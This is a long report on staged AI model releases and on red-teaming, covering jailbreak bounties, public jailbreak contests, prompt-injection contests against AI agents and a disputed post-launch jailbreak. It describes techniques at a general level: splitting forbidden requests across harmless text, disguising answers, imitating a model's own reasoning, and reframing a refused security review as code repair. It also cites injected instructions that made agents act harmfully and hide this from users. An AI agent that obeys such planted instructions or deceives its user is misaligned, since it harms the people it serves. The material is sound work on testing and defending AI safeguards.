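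OpenAI also gave four research groups access to the larger models. One, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, studied how extremists could misuse GPT-2. Another, at Cornell University, studied how susceptible people were to disinformation written by a model. These partners brought expertise OpenAI lacked, but they were too few to add many attempts.

GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests, so nobody needed a jailbreak to misuse it. It is fairer to judge the nine-month staged release by whether it revealed the misuse that came later, and in one case it did not. Players first reported sexual scenes involving children in AI Dungeon when the game ran on GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues had listed gaming among the model's beneficial uses and had monitored mainly for propaganda and spam.

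Other people's progress also limited how long OpenAI could usefully wait. Before the full release, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich who had planned to do the same changed his mind after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could not work for long, because motivated people could reproduce a model that OpenAI had already described.

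OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later gave GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" and contrasted it with iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report and later led policy work at the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). The contrast does seem overdrawn, since releasing successively larger versions of GPT-2 was very close to iterative deployment.

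In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi says GPT-2 was harmless but calls the worry about it "highly reasonable" at the time. That seems right, because the lack of misuse in the spring of 2019 could have meant either that the model was harmless or that the harmful version was not yet out. OpenAI had to release the larger versions to find out which.

### GPT-3 and the misuse nobody planned for

With GPT-3, OpenAI limited who could use the model instead. In June 2020 it began giving selected developers and researchers access over the internet, while keeping the model on its own computers. It reviewed what customers planned to build and capped how much text they could generate. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned over the next two years.

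OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or political groups secretly spread misleading content, and for malware written with Codex, its programming model. The hundreds of people it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of aims, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

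OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The company came to suspect that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

A small trial suited this question well because OpenAI knew exactly what it wanted to measure. A trial for misuse that nobody at the company had imagined would have been much harder to design. OpenAI admits that it was slower to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Its vetting of customers also missed the players of AI Dungeon.

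OpenAI ended the waiting list shortly before it published these lessons in March 2022, saying it had become more confident that it could detect misuse. Its experience with GPT-3 showed it what people wanted, which was useful for ChatGPT, but taught it little about how they would get round refusals, because GPT-3 had little training to refuse requests. OpenAI had seen people use role-play to produce racist material, but had had few chances to see them use role-play to get past a model's refusals, as ChatGPT's first users did.

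The company gave no dates or totals for each kind of misuse, so its account does not show how much it learned while access was limited and how much it learned afterwards. It took a similar approach with DALL-E 2, an image generator it offered to a small group in April 2022 and opened to everyone that September.

Stability AI also planned to release its rival image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages. The company first ran the model on its own computers and meant to publish the weights, or parameters, later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, someone leaked them 12 days after the first stage began. Anyone with a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring, so the company could no longer control access based on what it learned.

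### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more specific reasons for caution when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In its own tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had written programs to exploit many of them, mostly without human help. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public, though it noted that its policy on dangerous capabilities did not require this decision. thezvi observes that OpenAI had not known what GPT-2 could do to the world, whereas anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos Preview to attack widely used software if it had been released.

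Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose the participants because so many people depend on their software, and its terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

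The partners spent the time looking for flaws in software. Anthropic reported on 22 May, in its first update on the programme (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs were slower. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

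This stage therefore allowed time to repair other companies' software, but only 63 days passed before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. The usual convention allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it. Many of the flaws were probably still unpatched, so preventing their exploitation depended heavily on the new model's safeguards.

### What the partners could not find

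The partners had little chance of discovering how to get past those safeguards. They had permission to search for flaws and test whether an attacker could use them, so they had no reason to disguise such requests. The public version was supposed to block much of this work. Amazon's cloud business was among the launch partners in April, but as far as anyone knows, the trial had not revealed the way around Fable 5's refusals that Amazon's researchers found in June.

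Anthropic had planned a more suitable test. In April it said it would first try new safeguards on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos Preview. This resembles the GPT-2 approach because anyone can attack the safeguards while the model is too weak to do the worst damage. The test is imperfect because criminals have less to gain from breaking into a weaker model, and both they and people who attack for fun may save their best methods for a stronger one.

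On 2 June, a week before the public launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that the company, and as far as it knew every other developer, had "yet to develop". On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that the company had gone from limiting such a model to a handful of organisations to releasing a public version in less than three months.

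Anthropic's statement of 2 June is hard to reconcile, from the outside, with its decision on 9 June. The company may have finished its tests that week, or it may have been reluctant to reveal the launch date.

### Uninvited users

Some people got into Mythos Preview without an invitation. Members of a private Discord group told Bloomberg they had reached it on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the programme, according to Tech Brew (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from another firm. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later.

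Anthropic said it was investigating. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

The group bypassed the restriction on access, not the model's own safeguards, so the episode revealed little about how to jailbreak Fable 5. It did show that the limit on harm was weaker than the short list of partners suggested, because Anthropic was also relying on its contractors. The harm stayed small partly because the intruders did not want to cause any.

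Widening access also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one will is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The real chances are unknown and differ between a bank and a small charity. Still, a developer that plans to rely on restricted access for months should expect some outsiders to get in, and needs a way to detect them.

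### Who has to wait?

Restricting a defensive tool leaves some defenders without it. Tech Brew noted that the Discord group had Mythos Preview before the main US government cybersecurity agency did. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access only around the time of the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

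That expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations. The new ones came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in 1,000 of them had access.

The inequality is less severe than it sounds, because an organisation benefits when its suppliers fix their software. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people, so it made sense to start with them. Organisations that write their own programs lose most, since no supplier will search those programs for flaws. Some companies may also gain an advantage over competitors that have to wait.

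Waiting has another drawback if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to 12 months, and feared that some might release it without adequate safeguards. Students had reproduced GPT-2 within nine months. An organisation that gets access only after its attackers have a similar model gains nothing from the delay, and may lose time it needed for repairs.

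### Permanent vetting

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic no longer treated restricted access only as a step towards public release. On 6 October it expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks on their requests. The programme has three levels of access, and the original Glasswing members moved to the one called Specialized Access. The company has also offered selected biology researchers a version without its usual biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to the previous model, Mythos 5.1, as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations". Axios reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for security researchers, governments and corporate partners.

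Letting researchers apply for a version with fewer safeguards makes stricter public safeguards easier to justify, because researchers blocked by the public version have another way to get help. It may also remove a common reason for jailbreaking, which is needing an answer for legitimate work. But people using the less restricted version learn very little about whether the public version can withstand attack.

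### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of its most advanced new models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had delayed some launches and limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

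This measure is separate from the one in most headlines, a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train the next model. Neither affects the models already on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei presents both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as part of a wider argument that developers should slow down enough to build AI safely, though he still opposes stopping altogether.

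Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed less worried. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the financial cost of the delay, but it suggests that a company can announce a delay for safety without an immediate fall in its share price.

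The pause gives Anthropic time for repairs, and the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to work on safeguards, security and related problems. It has also let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. But the public can't try to break a new model while the company withholds it. If the same testers attack the improved classifiers with the same methods, the company may learn only that it has fixed the weaknesses it already knew about.

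A release limited to trusted partners leaves out hostile users. Anthropic could include them by putting the improved classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 first, since that model is already open to the public. Hostile users could then attack the classifiers for several weeks before a more capable model depended on them. This would not reveal exploits that work only on the newer model, and some attackers would keep their discoveries secret.

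## Do bug bounties and public jailbreak challenges narrow the gap?

A developer can also pay outsiders to attack a system. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reported exploits, and a public jailbreak challenge is a time-limited contest, open to anyone, to break a specified system. Both attract people who enjoy breaking things, who are mostly left out of a release to trusted partners. Anthropic has tried both on closely related safeguards. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but participants in the public challenge found one within a week.

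### Anthropic's two contests

The contests tested Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard made of two classifiers. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a model write many examples of each. One classifier checked the user's message, and the other read the answer as the guarded model wrote it and could cut it off partway.

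*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which people attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, free time and "demonstrated ethical judgment". About 183 actively took part. They had to find one method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another model graded the answers, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The top prize was $15,000.

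Over two months the participants put in an estimated 4,720 hours. The true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". They sent in 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. All 339 passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who failed there. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because that entrant had to feed the model parts of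 an answer. The four shared $55,000, including $20,000 for the universal jailbreak.

### Why the results differed

Anthropic changed the system between the contests, so the results don't show that an open crowd is better at breaking it than an invited group. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chat site, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then retrained the classifiers to refuse less, and reported that an updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The retraining alone could have made the system easier to break.

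The public challenge was also easier in other ways. It had fewer questions on a narrower subject. Participants got automatic feedback during the contest on whether an answer was detailed enough, while most bounty hunters got only one retry after feedback.

Luck may also have played a part. The two contests together produced one universal jailbreak in about 8,400 hours. If both systems had been equally hard to break, there would have been a 44% chance of it turning up in the public challenge, so the difference between none and one is very weak evidence. The four complete passes are harder to attribute to luck, because on the same assumption the chance of all four coming in the public challenge is about 4%. But entrants there could use a different method on each level, which is easier than finding one that works on every level.

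Anthropic's later bounties help separate these explanations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounties with much the same rules as the first. One of the systems tested had separate classifiers for messages and answers, like the system in the first bounty, but it refused only 0.07% of ordinary traffic. Bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks in it, after an average of 27 hours' work. They could therefore break this kind of defence once it refused less, which suggests the change in the system mattered more than the change to open entry.

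### Repairs between bounties

The later bounties revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the second classifier did not recognise it. Some participants in the public challenge had used similar disguises, such as innocent names for dangerous substances. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, and later added a screening step before it that uses less compute.

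The table shows how each version did. A serious jailbreak is one that answered more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None with full detail |
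| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic had avoided the prototype's main fault. The falling rate of serious jailbreaks suggests that the repairs worked, but the evidence is limited because participants found only one in the final version. If that version had been no stronger than the first one in the table, the expected number of serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts would have been 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

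### What counts as a win?

Anthropic's first bounty recorded no universal jailbreaks partly because Sharma and colleagues excluded one report that seemed to contain one. Anthropic found that a programming error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the classifier had worked, but that distinction would not have mattered to a criminal. Still, the bounty revealed the error in a prototype, so Anthropic could fix it before the public had access.

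Other wins were less impressive than they looked, because many of the best-scoring participants had exploited the grader more than they had bypassed the safeguards. They reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or asked for very long answers that accumulated points. Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions using two jailbreak methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

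Willison was disappointed that the first bounty was only for a universal jailbreak, since a method that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason was that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with nearly every step and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. That is a good argument about novices, but a trained chemist might need help with only one step. The questions also varied greatly in difficulty, with more than 30 reports containing an answer to the easiest and only four containing an answer to the hardest.

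### The crowd at DEF CON

The first large public jailbreak challenge was held at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to get eight companies' models to produce false, biased or dangerous answers, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Judges accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 entries (organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*).

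ITPro Today reports that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into factual errors. The most successful methods, such as asking for a story or claiming to be an authority on the subject, closely resembled ordinary use, so users could cause the same failures by accident.

The contest was a poor test of any company's preparations. The average participant had fewer than eight conversations, which left few chances to improve an attack. Some companies entered research models with little safety training, while others entered finished products with extra filters. The organisers published the conversations without naming the company behind each answer, so nobody could use them to check a developer's own results.

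The next year's event had a design more relevant to pre-launch testing, because such a contest directly measures what a developer's testing missed or its documentation left out. Participants used software from AISI to report flaws in a single model, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the winner's account, which CSET also published, they looked for flaws that the model card did not mention, and a panel judged their reports.

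Other public exercises have recruited people that a professional red team might lack. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot exercise in late 2024 that was open to every resident, and a challenge in Singapore that tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Both tested for a wider range of problems than contests for professional jailbreakers do.

### Contests on AI agents

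Contests have since moved on to agents, systems that use tools to act on a person's behalf. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI ran one with 44 simulated workplaces and 22 models, including several unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for example by revealing a patient's records. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

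Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when participants hid instructions in material the agent read, and in 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. A tester who only chatted with these agents would have missed the more successful type of attack.

Gray Swan ran a successor in late 2025 with a $40,000 prize fund. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Participants had to plant instructions that made an agent do something harmful, and in most scenarios the agent's reply also had to hide this from its user. In one scenario, an assistant marked an email about an urgent deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The success rate ranged from 0.5%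 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Throughout the contest, the number of successful attacks on every model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that participants had not come close to exhausting the exploits. But many of the successful attacks were closely related. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three most widely applicable groups of attacks also came from a single participant. A large crowd may therefore be useful mainly because it is more likely to include a few people who can write widely applicable attacks.

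NIST, the American standards agency, calls these contests "a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are". Dziemian and colleagues are more cautious about their own figures. Participants could see the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would have to guess much of this. But participants had only one turn to attack, whereas a real attacker might build up to a request over several.

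Gray Swan held five more rounds of the successor contest between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection and other developers, for attacks on the versions of agents that customers use. Testing those versions should remove some of the artificial conditions. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, puts the prize money in the relaunched arena at $300,000.

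### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has mostly paid for jailbreaks through private bounties on biology. It announced one for ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), and another for GPT-5 that autumn. It had already released both models, according to the announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) describes a $25,000 prize for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. Testing was due to begin on 16 September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), 40 days after GPT-5's launch, so the bounty could help OpenAI repair the model but could not reveal jailbreaks before its release.

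For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five and kept the prize at $25,000. In July 2026 it turned this bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the prize (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had found a universal jailbreak, or because it wanted more people to try. Outsiders cannot tell, because no results from these bounties are easy to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to sign an agreement to keep all prompts, model answers and findings secret.

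OpenAI ran its $500,000 open-weight challenge for GPT-OSS much more openly. The contest covered only the smaller of the two models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich research centre MCML, reports that more than 5,900 people signed up and over 600 entries or teams made the ranking. The winners' write-ups are public. One is by Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, who fooled the model with text that imitated its own reasoning, the weakness they later studied with Hadfield-Menell.

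Anyone could download GPT-OSS, so participants did not have to worry about losing an account. But OpenAI could not fix the copies people had already downloaded, so the findings could improve only its next models.

### What organisers publish

Secrecy is easier to justify for biology than for most subjects, because a published universal jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But a developer can keep the methods secret and still report how many people took part, how long they worked and how many succeeded. Anthropic did this for contests on equally dangerous subjects.

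| Contest | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty and public challenge | Participants, hours, payments, success rates and kinds of attack | Some details of the classifiers |
| DEF CON, 2023 | A report and the conversations | Which company's model wrote each answer |
| Gray Swan and AISI, spring 2025 | Success rates and some examples | Attacks in a private leaderboard |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | Success rates, testing software and 95 attacks on one model | Most of the successful attacks |
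| OpenAI's open-weight challenge, 2025 | Winners' write-ups | Nothing known |
| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025–26 | Rules and prizes | Any results |

Secrecy terms also affect who takes part. People who attack models for an audience gain little from a bounty that forbids them to mention their success. Pliny, who made his GPT-OSS jailbreak public, would be unlikely to join one. A private bounty may therefore miss some of the people most likely to attack on launch day, however much it pays.

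### How pay and scope direct the search

Participants look for whatever earns a prize. Anthropic's bounty paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve a method beyond that point. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with a better incentive.

The 2025 Gray Swan contest gave some of its prizes for the number of successful attacks, which rewards people for repeating a method that works. In the later contest, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed word counted again. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A contest could pay less for each variation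 on a known method.

A contest that pays only for new flaws can miss old methods that still work. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked entrants in its open-weight challenge to find flaws that nobody had identified before. This suits research, but many hostile users copy jailbreaks from the internet, so a developer that runs such a contest still needs to test known jailbreaks itself.

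Some programmes exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) left them out of the public Safety Bug Bounty it announced in March, and refers people interested in them to its occasional private campaigns. The public bounty accepts prompt injections that make an agent leak data or do harm, but only if they work at least half the time. A criminal could use a much less reliable injection. If he emailed one with a 5% success rate to 1,000 people who use such an agent, he would expect about 50 victims.

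OpenAI has a practical reason for this policy, since jailbreaks often have no specific fix. It may accept other flaws if they have one and lead directly to harm. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary security flaw by changing a few lines of code, whereas blocking one jailbreak may leave many variations that still work. A public offer to pay for every jailbreak could also bring in thousands of screenshots of rude replies.

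Ordinary security flaws also earn larger rewards than jailbreaks. OpenAI's older bounty program for such flaws had rewarded 409 reports by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In November the company raised the top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional cases (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). That is more than three times the prize for a universal biology jailbreak, so a skilled attacker who wants money has good reason to look for ordinary flaws first.

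### Protection for people outside the contests

Researchers who find an exploit outside a contest may hesitate to report it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that companies' terms of service discourage honest testing, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. It proposes a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish public-interest research in these ways. It also argues that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute, because they admit too few kinds of people, provide too little funding and depend on the companies' interests.

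The main difficulty is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. A developer could reduce this risk by protecting only people who report a flaw promptly, avoid harming others and keep dangerous details private. It might still suspend an account by mistake, but it could promise a quick appeal.

Even a well-protected researcher usually reports a flaw to one company, although other companies' models may have it too. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning worked in the Gray Swan contest of spring 2025, in the open-weight challenge that August and in Gray Swan's next contest, where they had the highest success rate of 27 kinds of attack, though only 4.3%.

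These results support a shared system that would pass each flaw report to every developer whose model might be vulnerable. Gray Swan partly did this by giving each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on open-weight ones, and giving the complete collection to AISI and its American counterpart. The maker of a weak model therefore did not receive the attacks on Claude, which would probably have been among the most useful to it.

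Sending every exploit to every company would make leaks more likely and might embarrass the company whose model failed first. The two government institutes could avoid some of this if they tested each new attack on all the models and told only the affected developers.

### Do contests predict what happens after launch?

A contest can predict what will happen after a launch only if it ends beforehand and tests the system the public will use. OpenAI's biology bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 began too late, and its open-weight challenge opened on launch day. The prototype in Anthropic's first bounty refused too many requests to be a product. Anthropic's bounty before the release of Claude Fable 5 is a better test, since hostile users attacked that model soon afterwards. The company's HackerOne programme after the launch is also a better test.

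One of the later bounties on Constitutional Classifiers made the system look more secure than it was. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak that gave full detail. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that version, with considerable effort and automated tools. These experts were testers, not hostile members of the public, but their success shows that a large bounty can miss jailbreaks that a few determined people will find.

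Contests have been better at predicting which models are easier to break. The organisers of the 2025 Gray Swan contest tried its best attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, two models that had not taken part, and both broke their rules in most scenarios within 100 attempts. Claude models were the most resistant in both that contest and the late 2025 one. A company can use these results to help choose a model, but not to predict how soon someone will break it.

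People who enter contests are still volunteers who follow rules. They report what they find and attack the targets the organisers choose. Anthropic selected its bounty hunters partly for their ethics, and OpenAI vets applicants for its biology bounties. Someone who wants to make a weapon could use stolen accounts or bribe an employee, which no contest would allow.

The rules can also handicap the developer. During its public challenge, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that participants had a fixed target. On a live product, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and block new methods once it noticed them. A more realistic contest would allow these defences and record how long each exploit took to find and how long it kept working.

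## What happened when the heavily tested Claude Fable 5 was released?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak. Testers had by then spent thousands of hours, by Anthropic's count, attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The method that alarmed the government was at most a narrow jailbreak, and experts disagreed about whether it was one at all.

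Fable 5 needed strong safeguards because it is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working attack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the most capable public Claude model. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could have made that ability available to anyone.

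### The tests before 9 June

Most testers worked on realistic tasks such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so a failed attempt normally meant the safeguards had worked, not that the model was unable to do the task.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result by launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 calls per task | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |
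| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two methods | One attack on Firefox and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
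| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | — | No completed task, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Just over two days | Answers to single questions, and some steps of longer attacks |

Most of the outside effort therefore went into attacking a substitute for Fable 5. By the rule of three, the 2,000 failed submissions in the private bounty are compatible with a true success rate of up to 1 in 670. A determined attacker could also automate attacks and return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, but Anthropic acknowledged that bounty hunters could do neither.

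AISI's result was the least reassuring. Its testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably a whole one. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short test, and it was still improving its method when Anthropic launched the model.

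According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wanted to make universal jailbreaks so difficult to develop that it could detect and stop anyone who used one. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which some of them disliked.

### Pliny's claim

Within two days of the launch, Pliny the Liberator announced that he had used several AI agents together to "liberate" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of its answers about cyberattacks, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty, says in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about also worked on the first day.

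Anthropic denied that Pliny had broken its safety systems. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, according to the company, he had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models. Such coaxing does not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

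Where Fable 5 did not write the answer, the classifiers may have blocked the request and passed it to Opus 4.8, as they should. Anthropic can check this in its records, but outsiders have only the company's word and Pliny's screenshots.

Pliny also published what he said was Fable 5's system prompt. A similar leak embarrassed Microsoft in 2023, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself. Whether such a leak does harm can depend on whether the company was trying to keep the prompt secret.

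### From Amazon's report to the order of 12 June

In the same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. With several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. This account comes from *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Moussouris, to whom Anthropic had privately shown the report. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

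Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including other companies' models.

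The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

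The two sides described the negotiations differently. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government issued the order reluctantly because Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a Politico report in which officials said they had pleaded with Anthropic for hours.

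### What worried the government

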